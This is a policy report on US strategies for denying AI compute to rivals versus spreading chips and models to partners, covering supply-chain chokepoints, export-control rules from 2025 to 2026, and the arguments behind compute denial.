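# When AI strategy should switch between denying compute and spreading AI to partners: indicators and thresholds

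## What compute denial and partner diffusion mean

Compute denial and partner diffusion are two strategies open to a state that leads in artificial intelligence (AI). Compute is the processing power, mostly from advanced chips in data centres, that developers use to train and run AI models. Under compute denial, the leading state keeps a rival from getting advanced chips, chip-making tools, rented compute or model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model), an approach modelled on nuclear nonproliferation. Under partner diffusion, it spreads its own chips, cloud services and models to allied and non-aligned countries.

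To compete with China, the United States both denies it compute and spreads AI to partners, and American analysts disagree about how much weight each deserves. The better mix depends on how large and durable the US lead is, whether AI speeds up its own development, how AI affects the military balance, and how soon other countries could get the same technology elsewhere. All of these can change, and some analysts want governments to decide in advance what evidence would make them change course.

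### From chip-making tools to users

Large American companies do most AI chip design, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026); Nvidia leads, followed by AMD and Broadcom. Designers send their finished designs to factories, called fabs, usually in Asia. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, estimates that the Taiwanese company TSMC does about 90% of the world's most advanced fabrication.

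Fabs depend in turn on toolmakers. Only ASML, a Dutch company, builds the extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) scanners that print the finest circuit patterns. Lin's *Beyond TSMC and EUV*, using market data from about 2021, finds that production of many less famous machines was nearly as concentrated. American firms made over 90% of several kinds of tools for laying thin films on a wafer, and two Japanese firms, Screen and Tokyo Electron, made 96% of the machines that coat wafers with light-sensitive resist.

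A packaging plant completes an AI chip by joining the logic die from the fab, which does the arithmetic, to stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which supply data quickly enough for the die to keep working. The chips go into servers in data centres, whose owners use the servers or rent out time on them. Developers train models on this hardware. Users then reach a model over the internet or, if the developer has published the weights (an open-weight model), download it and run it on their own machines.

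Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compares these stages using the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a measure of market concentration. The index is the sum of the squares of suppliers' market shares, multiplied by 10,000. A monopoly scores 10,000 and four equal suppliers score 2,500. US antitrust agencies consider a market highly concentrated above 1,800. The table gives Akimitsu's figures as of July 2026, with an example of government intervention at each stage.

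| Stage | Largest share | Index | Example of intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallium, a metal used in chips | China, 99% | 9,804 | Chinese export licences and a ban on sales to the US |
| EUV scanners | ASML, 100% | about 10,000 | Dutch export controls |
| High-bandwidth memory | largest of three firms, about 57% | 4,174 | US limits on sales to China |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, 90% | 8,100 | US licence rules for packaging firms |
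| AI chips | one firm, 86% | not available | US licences by destination or end use |
| Cloud services | top three firms, 63% | 1,410 | US limits on remote access |
| Use of leading models | largest firm, 19% | about 1,150 | controls on exporting weights |

Supply is less concentrated closer to the user, so a government can most effectively deny the items near the top of the table. Akimitsu notes that a 1% rise in an input's price raises the product's cost by 1% times the input's share of that cost. Gallium makes up so little of a chip's cost that even a large price rise barely matters, but a chipmaker cannot make the chip without gallium.

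Limits on some stages of chip production also affect AI more specifically than limits on others. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging in 2025 but only about 12% of its advanced logic dies. A limit on high-bandwidth memory would therefore affect AI chips almost exclusively, while a limit on advanced logic would also affect many other products. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* reports that Samsung alone shipped an estimated 7 million memory stacks to Chinese customers in December 2024, before new American controls nearly closed that market.

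No country controls the whole compute supply chain. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) points out that American designers and cloud firms need Asian fabs, memory and assembly, and that the fabs need foreign tools and materials. China has large capacity in older types of chips, assembly and cloud services, but faces constraints in several advanced segments.

### The instruments of each strategy

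Denial works mainly through export licences. A licence rule can apply to a destination (such as China, for any advanced chip), an end use (such as a data centre in a third country that will serve Chinese companies) or a manufacturer (such as a fab working for a chip designer whom regulators have not approved). The United States uses all three, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a law firm's guide to the rules. A rule's effect depends heavily on how officials review applications. Under a "presumption of denial" they normally refuse, and under case-by-case review they weigh each one.

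An entity list names particular companies. In October 2023, the United States listed two Chinese chip designers and their subsidiaries. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* explains that the effect reached well beyond American exporters, because foundries making chips for those companies needed an American licence before delivering the chips.

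Limits on remote access cover rented compute, which WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes as using chips in another company's data center without receiving any hardware, software or technology. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Chinese companies that could not lawfully buy the best chips appeared free to rent time on them in neighbouring countries until an American rule set a limit in November 2026. Controls on chip-making tools act more slowly, by stopping the rival from making its own chips. *The Closing Window* (2026) adds that these controls help governments keep track of new chips, which is easier when chips come from few sources.

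*The Closing Window to Win*, from the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), calls for "full-stack diffusion", meaning the promotion of American products at every layer from chips to models, through financing, standards-setting and export controls. Governments can also ease licences for a favoured country or endorse a commercial deal, such as Microsoft's with G42, the leading technology company in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). The pitch to partners tends to emphasise ownership. NYU DRI's *The AI Race Will Be Won in the Market* quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, telling partner nations that American companies would build their AI infrastructure and that "it's yours".

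Open-weight release is the cheapest way to spread AI because users supply the hardware. China may be using it too. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* suggests that the open release of near-frontier Chinese models may be an attempt to undercut American market share.

### Control, diffusion and leverage

Winter-Levy (2024) sorted American opinion into three strategies in *The AI Export Dilemma*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace paper that followed dozens of interviews with companies, officials and analysts in the United States, the Gulf and India.

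A strategy of control shares the most advanced AI only with a small group of close allies: Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, probably Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea, and perhaps some other democracies. India, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye and the UAE are excluded. Its supporters include many national security officials and analysts who expect dramatic advances soon. They fear that a host government could steal model weights from a data centre on its soil or seize the building, and that more competitors in the AI race would leave everyone less time for safety testing.

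Diffusion means getting American technology into foreign markets as fast as possible. Business interests support it, as do analysts who expect AI to develop more gradually. They argue that the first suppliers of cloud computing and AI software have an advantage because customers find it costly to switch, and that countries denied American chips will turn to China or help build a rival supply chain. They cite American controls on commercial satellites, which may have helped foreign competitors grow.

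Under a strategy of leverage, Washington trades access country by country for concessions, such as security standards in data centres or looser ties with the Chinese company Huawei. Winter-Levy thought that the Biden administration was drifting towards this strategy. Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) later described the Biden administration's "AI Diffusion Rule" as an attempt to balance control, promotion and leverage. Despite its name, the rule would have extended licensing to chip exports worldwide.

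Winter-Levy calls these groupings crude and notes that the same person may want controls on chips but not on software. The groupings also do not exactly match the two strategies defined above, because control is broader than compute denial. Someone who wants to keep chips from China may welcome them in Riyadh, while a supporter of control in Winter-Levy's sense wants them in neither place.

### Partners, the rival and everyone

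Arguments about "exporting AI" often conflate three decisions. One is whether to supply partners, for instance whether an Emirati or Brazilian company may buy American chips. The worries there are that the chips will be stolen or resold, or that the host will be unreliable.

Another question is whether to sell to the rival itself. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips for China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Someone can favour wide sales to partners and oppose sales to China, or accept sales to China and still want tight conditions on sales to the Gulf. Partner diffusion here does not include sales to the rival.

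Publishing a model's weights differs from both compute denial and partner diffusion because nobody chooses who receives them. A university in Nairobi and a military laboratory in a rival state can download the same file.

The decisions still affect one another. When a partner's data centre rents its chips to Chinese companies, selling chips to that partner also gives the rival compute. Open weights are more useful to a country that has the chips to run them.

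### Two views of what AI is

The superweapon view is that advanced AI could give its first holder a decisive and lasting advantage. Winter-Levy considers a June 2024 memo by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, its clearest statement. Aschenbrenner expected breakthroughs within a few years that would speed up science and affect the global balance of power. If the first state to get there suddenly pulls ahead of the rest, delaying a rival even briefly may justify large sacrifices. In *The AI Balance of Power*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, Segal applies the same idea to the middle powers, which may never catch up if advanced models can rapidly improve themselves.

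The general-purpose view is that AI resembles electricity or computing, where advantage comes from wide adoption. The political scientists Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, whom Winter-Levy quotes, describe the effects of such technologies on the balance of power as "broad, delayed, and shaped by indirect productivity spillovers". The state whose firms, schools and armed forces learn to use the technology at scale then gains the most, whoever invented it. Supporters point to Britain's attempt to keep its textile machinery secret during the Industrial Revolution, which by their account mainly lost British companies foreign customers. On this view, a ban on chip exports gains a little time but loses a market.

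### Indicators, thresholds, signposts and triggers

An indicator is a quantity that people can observe and that bears on which strategy is better. Four matter most.

- Lead is how far one side is ahead, in months, in measured capability or in compute. The unit matters. Segal puts the American share of the world's GPU cluster performance (the combined power of its large groups of AI chips) at about 75% in May 2025 and the Chinese share at 15%. Yet Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 frontier models in Akimitsu's sample for that year, and American ones 68.
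- Research feedback is AI speeding up the research that produces better AI. If it is strong, a small lead can grow by itself.
- Military effect is what AI does to the balance of forces. The gravest case concerns second-strike survivability, the ability of enough nuclear forces to survive an attack and retaliate.
- Commoditization is a capability becoming cheap and available from many suppliers. Closely tied to it is the substitution rate, how quickly a denied actor gets an adequate replacement by building, buying, copying or stealing. Georgetown Law's *Diffuse and Democratize* contrasts a "fast-copy" world, where advantage goes to whoever puts AI to use best, with a "bottlenecked" one, where it goes to whoever controls access.

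A threshold is the value of an indicator, given the others, at which the better strategy changes. Suppose that a government withholds chips because it believes its rival needs five years to make adequate ones. The threshold might be eighteen months: if the rival can replace the chips sooner than that, denial costs more than it gains. Strong research feedback would move the threshold, since even a year's delay could then be worth having. (These numbers are invented for illustration.)

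A signpost is an indicator that the government chooses in advance to show whether its plan's assumptions are failing, such as the share of domestically made chips in the rival's new data centres. It becomes a trigger when the government also ties a particular value to a stated action, for example a review of all chip licences once that share passes half. Analysts estimate where a threshold lies and the government decides where to set a trigger, and either can get it wrong. A government that doubts its estimates may also give weight to option value, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known.

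### Who decides

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes the export rules, keeps the Entity List and decides licence applications, but it does not always lead. According to BIS (2026), the remote-access rule of November 2026 was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates security policy. WilmerHale took this wording as a sign that agencies disagreed over whether to issue the rule.

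Congress supplies the legal power for export controls, chiefly through the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. BIS had supported a bill to extend that power to remote access, but the bill had not become law when BIS issued its rule, and WilmerHale considers it unclear whether the existing statute covers everything in the rule. Congress also investigates enforcement. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reported that House Democrats were seeking records in November 2026 on how officials had handled a chip-diversion case involving Nvidia.

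Beijing decides how much to invest in Chinese substitutes and when to use its own chokepoints. It began requiring licenses for gallium exports in 2023 and banned gallium sales to the United States in 2024. Segal thinks the Chinese Communist Party firmly controls the country's technology companies, even where their interests differ from the state's.

Partner governments influence both strategies, and Washington cannot simply override them. The Dutch and Japanese governments control exports of the lithography machines their companies build. The Gulf states and India want their own AI industries and can turn to Chinese suppliers. Saudi Arabia, for example, invested $400 million in the Chinese developer Zhipu AI while facing limits on American chips.

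Firms choose what to build, where to put data centres and whether to publish model weights. Segal compares about $3.3 billion of federal spending on non-defence AI research in fiscal 2025 with more than $109 billion of private American investment in AI in 2024. Segal also notes that the leading laboratories understand their systems better than regulators do. Officials who want to know how large the lead is, or whether AI has begun to speed up AI research, must get much of the answer from companies with a commercial interest in the resulting policy.

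## How US chip and model controls changed from January 2025 to November 2026

The United States first restricted sales of its most powerful AI chips to China in October 2022. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, says the controls have expanded progressively since then, "albeit in fits and starts". After January 2025, the government also loosened them several times.

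Most of the rules measure chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. Nvidia's H100, the standard chip for training large models in 2023 and 2024, has a TPP of about 16,000.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule on 15 January 2025, five days before Joe Biden left office. It was one of a series of rules issued, according to Cleary's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025), in the last weeks of his administration and the first days of Donald Trump's. BIS justified the new controls on national security grounds and said the exceptions would "cultivate secure ecosystems for the responsible diffusion" of AI (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025).

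The rule sorted countries into three tiers. The United States and eighteen close allies, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, could buy chips almost freely. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes remained under a presumption of denial. All other countries, including India, Poland, Israel and the UAE, were in the middle tier, and each had a cap of 790 million TPP through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s.

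Companies had several ways to buy chips outside the cap. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes an exception for limited amounts of compute and two types of approved data-centre operator. A "universal" operator, from the United States or certain allied and partner countries, could build around the world under a single authorisation. A "national" operator could come from any country not under an arms embargo but could build only in specified places. Universal operators could put no more than 7% of their AI compute in any one middle-tier country, which would have kept most of the large American cloud companies' chips in the United States or close allies.

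BIS also controlled model weights. The control covered closed-weight models that had taken more than 10^26 operations to train, and exempted open weights.

Companies generally had to comply with the rule by 15 May 2025, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). On 13 May, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, arguing that the requirements would have stifled American innovation and harmed relations with dozens of countries by placing them in a second tier. Industry and partner governments had also protested, according to Morrison Foerster.

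BIS promised to replace the Diffusion Rule but took eighteen months to publish a replacement. Meanwhile the rule stayed in the federal code, and companies could not be sure which parts of it still reflected official guidance. Southeast Asian data centres kept renting compute to Chinese companies. According to National Law Review, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand were regularly among the ten largest importers of advanced American AI chips, ranking far higher than their economies would suggest.

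### The H20 and the 2025 trade talks

Nvidia had designed the H20 for Chinese customers, with a TPP of about 2,400 to keep it under limits that BIS set in 2023. In April 2025, the government told Nvidia that it would also need a licence to export the H20 to China, because buyers might use it in supercomputers there. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion, mainly for stock it could no longer sell.

In July, Nvidia said the government had assured it that licences would be granted. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the restart of sales was part of a deal over rare-earth magnets, which American manufacturers needed from China. He also argued that selling China weaker American chips would keep its developers dependent on American technology. CBS News later reported in *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had agreed to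 give the US government 15% of the revenue. Chinese regulators then summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20 and discouraged companies from buying it.

The two governments made a more explicit exchange that autumn. In September, BIS extended the Entity List's restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed firms. Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One-Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* (2025) explains that Washington suspended this "Affiliates Rule" after Trump met Xi Jinping, China's president, in South Korea. In return, Beijing suspended its October controls on rare earths and agreed to license exports of gallium, germanium and other minerals to American users. BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025) set the suspension to end on 9 November 2026.

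### The H200 rule of January 2026

Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had lobbied for months for access to the Chinese market. He had also helped defeat the Gain AI Act, a bill that would have given American buyers first claim on AI chips, by leading a lobbying effort that Eastland describes in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* as backed by the White House.

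BIS put the H200 decision into regulation on 15 January 2026. Chips qualify for case-by-case review if their TPP is below 21,000 and their memory bandwidth (how quickly they exchange data with memory) is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X meet these limits. An exporter must show that it has enough supply for American customers and that making chips for China will not divert foundry capacity from those customers. The buyer must screen anyone who will use the chips remotely, and military users are excluded. A buyer that rents out the chips needs BIS's agreement to pass model weights trained on them to users whom the exporter has not disclosed.

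The rule's preamble also caps shipments of a chip to China and Macau at 50% of the amount shipped to customers for use in the United States. The regulation applies the same percentage to TPP, which gives the same result unless the exporter sells a different version in each country. BIS counts American sales from the chip's launch to the date of the application. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to American customers by then, it could export up to 500,000 to China and Macau. A chip's cap therefore rises the longer it is sold in the United States, and AMD's chips have separate caps, so the rule does not limit China's total computing power.

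Only exports from the United States qualify. Chips made in Taiwan must therefore enter the United States before going to China, and an independent American laboratory must test samples of each shipment while it is in the country. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, but this route also let Washington impose a 25% import tariff on the chips, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026).

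BIS said the change was necessary "to ensure the national security benefits of U.S. leadership" in AI, and that the conditions were meant to keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding America's. It expected about 100 more licence applications a year. BIS head Jeffrey Kessler said that controls should evolve as technology changes and that the sales would strengthen the American "technology ecosystem".

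Seattle Chinese Times' *Nvidia Faces Intensified Congressional Scrutiny Over AI Chip Exports to China* (2026), citing Reuters, reported that Nvidia had consulted its customers Alibaba and ByteDance about the proposed licence requirements. It is unclear whether their advice affected the rule.

### Approved in Washington, held up in Hong Kong

The United States approved ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy H200s. Beijing, which wanted its technology companies to use Chinese processors, restricted imports. By November 2026, about 600,000 H200s were held in Hong Kong without permission to enter mainland China, according to the Reuters reporting that Financial Express cites, and several large internet companies had obtained only about 10,000 each.

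Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to Chinese customers in the quarter that ended on 25 October, about 2% of its revenue. The figure covers Nvidia's whole Hopper generation of licensed data-centre chips, though some outlets attributed all of it to the H200. It cannot include most of the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong, because $2.4 billion spread across them would be $4,000 a chip, a small fraction of an H200's price.

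On 17 November, Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company was no longer shipping licensed H200 chips to China, but gave no reason. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, said China had already largely refused deliveries (The Vanguard USA, *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China*, 2026).

### The June 2026 directive on Anthropic's models

In June 2026, the US government also briefly restricted finished models. Its directive required a licence to give Mythos and Fable, two models from the American developer Anthropic, to any foreign person. Under US export law, a foreign national inside the United States can count as a foreign person, so blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough to comply. Anthropic withdrew the models worldwide, then restored access after the government issued an exemption on 26 June.

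The Diffusion Rule had treated close allies more generously than other countries, but the directive applied to British and Japanese users as much as to Chinese ones. The directive was also the only measure in this period aimed at particular models.

### The November 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released its replacement for the Diffusion Rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. It is an interim final rule, so it applies while the public is still commenting. It uses "Super Intelligence" wherever earlier rules used "Artificial Intelligence", following an executive order.

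Its main control covers rented compute. A company needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the data centre will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. The embargoed countries are China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and 18 others. A subsidiary counts as headquartered in its ultimate parent's country. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, puts the limit at about 750 H100s or H200s. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported training its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 chips of similar processing power, so sending chips to a data centre to rent it a cluster of that size would now require a licence.

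Operators cannot avoid the limit by splitting a customer's work between sites, because the rule adds together "linked data centers" that share workloads. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a data centre's owner must also apply for a licence if, after the chips are delivered, it starts renting them to Chinese companies above the limit. Exporters need records of how the data centre checks its customers' ownership, and they must treat a refusal to provide those records as a warning sign. Operators that were already over the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. BIS reviews applications case by case. It exempted the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies, which it considers a smaller threat.

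Some press accounts describe this control inaccurately. It applies to data centres anywhere that serve companies from arms-embargoed nations, but the summary of CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) refers to data centres in those nations. It requires a licence above a certain volume, but The Vanguard's report on the H200 says it bars advanced chips from foreign data centres with Chinese customers.

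BIS calls the control "a logical extension of existing controls". WilmerHale points out that BIS had previously advised that providing computing capacity fell outside the export rules. BIS now says its October 2023 rule had already prohibited renting out such capacity to Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster considers these claims about past deployments open to dispute. Because of these claims, data-centre operators in Southeast Asia could face enforcement over deals they had thought lawful.

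The rule also adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the countries where advanced chips require a licence, because BIS sees a higher risk of diversion there. About 40 countries were already on the list, according to The Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026). Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt in the five new countries if they meet reporting requirements, so an American cloud company can still equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor cannot. Holland & Knight also list the UAE as newly covered, but the rule's summary does not name it, and it was probably covered already. BIS warned that governments that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or a lower status in the export-control system.

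Chip factories face tighter rules too. They must presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted data-centre chip unless they can show otherwise. BIS has narrowed the ways to show this for chips from designers in countries that need licences. Designers from Israel, for example, can no longer qualify as "authorized" and need individual approval.

BIS formally removed the Diffusion Rule, which it says it never enforced. This also ended the rule's licence exceptions and its control on closed model weights.

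The financial effect is uncertain. Jefferies, an investment bank, estimated that the rule could cost Nvidia between $44 billion and $62 billion of data-centre revenue in the following year, but Kress expected no effect on total revenue because other customers were already waiting for the chips.

### Shenzhen and the defence bill

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the rule took effect. China's commerce ministry had threatened countermeasures that week, and Beijing's suspension of its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire later that month. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reported that both sides nonetheless promised closer cooperation on AI and an action plan for "strategic stability". The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported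 that earlier meetings had extended the trade truce to 10 January 2027 and that the leaders expected to meet again at the December G20 summit in Miami. The new chip rule remained in force after the meeting.

Congress was meanwhile preparing to go further. Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) quoted House Speaker Mike Johnson as seeing a growing consensus for limits. Jensen Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November, days before the rule came out, after admitting to an affair with Alice Huang, whom US authorities suspect of spying for China. She was a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company and Nvidia customer under investigation for export violations. He returned after 11 days and testified on 1 December. According to Representative Gregory Meeks, he accepted that some Nvidia chips had ended up in China. He maintained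 in writing that Nvidia had obeyed the law and that he never believed Alice Huang was a spy.

By 3 December, House and Senate leaders and the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee had agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress had still to pass. As Eastland describes them, the AI Overwatch Act would limit remote access and, for at least 18 months, block sales to China and other countries of concern of chips at the level of Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* reports that the act would also give Congress a larger role in reviewing changes to export rules. The Chip Security Act would require a way to track exported chips. The Match Act would press allies to restrict chip-making equipment for China, and would let American officials impose controls on foreign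 companies if negotiations failed. Legislators had replaced the Match Act's ban on servicing some machines already in China with a requirement to get permission.

Under the Overwatch Act, the ban on Blackwell-class chips would last at least 18 months, even if Huawei could supply an equivalent within a year.

### Whether the indicators had moved

Officials may have relied on classified estimates, so an indicator could have influenced a decision without appearing in the stated reasons. The public record still supports some judgments about each shift.

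The substitution rate helps explain the Diffusion Rule, because chip imports into Southeast Asia showed that Chinese companies could replace chips they could not buy with rented ones. The change of administration probably explains when the rule was issued and why it was dropped, since Biden's officials had little time left and Trump's had no attachment to it. Between January and May 2025, DeepSeek released a strong reasoning model, R1, which suggested that the American lead was smaller than many had thought. But BIS justified dropping the rule by citing its burden on companies and its effect on diplomacy.

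The US justified stopping H20 sales by citing a possible military use. Three months later it let sales of the same chip to the same potential buyers restart, and Lutnick linked that decision to the magnet negotiations. The Affiliates Rule is an even clearer case of trading controls for concessions, because the US and Chinese governments announced what each was giving up.

Kessler's argument that technology had moved on partly explains the change for the H200, since a limit fixed in 2023 becomes stricter relative to the best American chips each time Nvidia releases a new generation. The H20 had about 15% of the H100's TPP. The same share of a Blackwell B200's TPP of about 36,000 would be roughly 5,400, but BIS allowed chips approaching 21,000. Nvidia's lobbying, the tariff revenue and Trump's talks with Xi explain the rest better than any measured change in China's capabilities. Meeks has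 also pointed to Nvidia's reported $25 million gift towards the White House ballroom, which he says came months before the approval. The timing alone does not show that the gift influenced the decision.

Supporters of the sales also argued that a ban would give Huawei a protected home market. The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* considers this argument, Huang's warning, the strongest case against the controls. Beijing's own restrictions weaken it, since they sheltered Huawei from the H200 even while Washington was allowing sales.

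The June directive is harder to assess. A new model can change what an attacker can do as soon as it becomes available, so a military indicator could explain an order aimed at two named models. That indicator could not explain the exemption, because the models had not become less capable by 26 June. New safeguards or the harm from cutting off every foreign user are more plausible reasons.

Of these changes, the November rule most plausibly responded to an indicator. Chinese companies had been renting chips abroad for several years, and four of the five countries the rule added were the ones whose imports had jumped. BIS had already supported a bill on remote access, and companies had expected some of the changes. The scandal at Nvidia may explain why the rule came out that week. Trade diplomacy probably didn't cause it, since the administration published the rule three days before Trump met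 Xi.

Scandal played a larger part in Congress. Nvidia's lobbyists defeated Senator Jim Banks's Gain AI Act in 2025. Congressional leaders accepted his Overwatch Act a year later, after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had become a liability. Huang's testimony confirmed that some chips had been diverted, which many legislators already believed.

The dangers listed in the November rule include weapons of mass destruction, advanced conventional weapons, cyber-espionage and "algorithmic theft". All of them concern military effects or the protection of American technology. BIS did not mention research feedback.

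## The case for denying compute to rivals

Leopold Aschenbrenner's June 2024 memo, *Situational Awareness*, described a larger danger than those BIS listed in November 2026. In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, he argued that the first country to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, would dominate all others militarily. He added that a dictator who had it could make his own rule permanent, because robot soldiers and police would never join a rebellion.

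In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, a founder of the data company Scale AI, compare AI with nuclear weapons. They share much of this alarm but disagree with Aschenbrenner about how to deal with China.

### The argument in four premises

Supporters of denial differ on the details, but their case rests on four premises.

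1. Compute is scarce, countable and held by few suppliers. A researcher can memorise an algorithm and a thief can copy data, but chips are physical objects that inspectors can find. The concentrated supply chain lets a few governments limit sales. Demand is also very high. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) estimated in *The Compute Coalition* that the biggest American technology companies would spend some $670 billion on compute clusters that year, about 2% of US GDP.
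2. Capability follows compute. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a correlation of over 95% between the compute used for a model and its scores on standard benchmarks. They add that scaling laws, which predict how performance improves with compute, have held while compute grew by fifteen orders of magnitude. Chhabra (2025), speaking for Anthropic at a Senate hearing, called access to advanced chips and chip-making tools the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China catch up. Talent and algorithms may matter as much, but Washington has less control over them.
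3. A lead can compound. If AI does AI research, a few months could separate systems of roughly human ability from much stronger ones. Denial might then need to work only for a short time. Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast-coming changes* reported in January 2026 that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thought world-transforming AI could be two years away.
4. The worst outcomes outweigh lost sales. Amodei compared selling H200s to China with "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is 'Crazy'* (2026). Against that risk, supporters weigh revenue that Nvidia could largely replace.

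In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition lost 31 tanks and destroyed over 3,000, which Aschenbrenner attributed to a lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology. He expected superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so that a lead of one to three years would be as decisive. He thought such a lead might even let a country destroy a rival's nuclear forces before they could retaliate.

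This comparison assumes that armies and factories can absorb inventions as fast as AI produces them, which Hendrycks and colleagues doubt. They write that even with a superintelligent design for missile defence, a country could build the system only as fast as its existing industry allowed. They also note that Britain introduced tanks in the First World War but Germany made better use of them in the Second.

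Aschenbrenner called chip controls "incredibly prescient", but he was less confident in them than many who share his fears because he thought China could compete with chips made on an older, 7-nanometre process. He estimated that making an Nvidia chip, including its memory and packaging, costs less than 20% of its price, and that chips account for 50–60% of the cost of a data centre. On those figures, if manufacturing cost China three times as much and nothing else changed, a data centre would cost at most about a quarter more. High costs alone would not stop China, but a shortage of chips might, and he considered the quantity China could produce a critical open question.

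He worried more about electricity, which China adds far faster than the United States, and about theft. He expected American algorithms to be worth as much as a cluster ten or even a hundred times larger, and thought Chinese spies could easily steal them. He therefore considered securing American laboratories the most urgent step. His memo is a better argument for denying China model weights and research secrets than for denying it chips.

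Later supporters gave priority to chips. Amodei told ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, that Chinese developers' ability to keep making near-frontier models would depend on getting far more chips. An Anthropic paper on how the US-China contest might look in 2028 calls compute "the most important ingredient" for frontier models and urges democracies not to squander their lead in it. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it would gain commercially from the policy it recommends. The policy also has supporters outside the AI companies. In a 2026 statement published by the Hudson Institute, a think tank, Feith cited Anthropic's Mythos model and recent chip smuggling in arguing that the United States must win the AI race with China. The main bill for this policy in Congress is the AI Overwatch Act.

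Many supporters of denying compute to rivals also want to share AI with partners. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* quotes an essay by Amodei in which democracies offer the benefits of powerful AI to more and more countries "in exchange for supporting the coalition's strategy to promote democracy". Denying chips to China makes that offer more valuable, because countries outside the coalition would have fewer good alternatives.

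### Chips and enriched uranium

Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium". Both are hard to make and have few suppliers. More compute produces a more capable model, much as more fissile material can produce a larger explosion. Governments have decades of practice tracking nuclear material through export licences, measurements before and after shipment, and groups of supplier countries that share information about suspicious buyers.

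The proposed system for chips works in a similar way. A seller would apply for a licence naming the chips, the buyer and any planned transfers. The buyer would report each resale or move. Inspectors would visit data centres, compare the chips there with the declared inventory, and check that owners had destroyed chips they reported as obsolete. Cameras that reveal tampering would watch the chips between visits.

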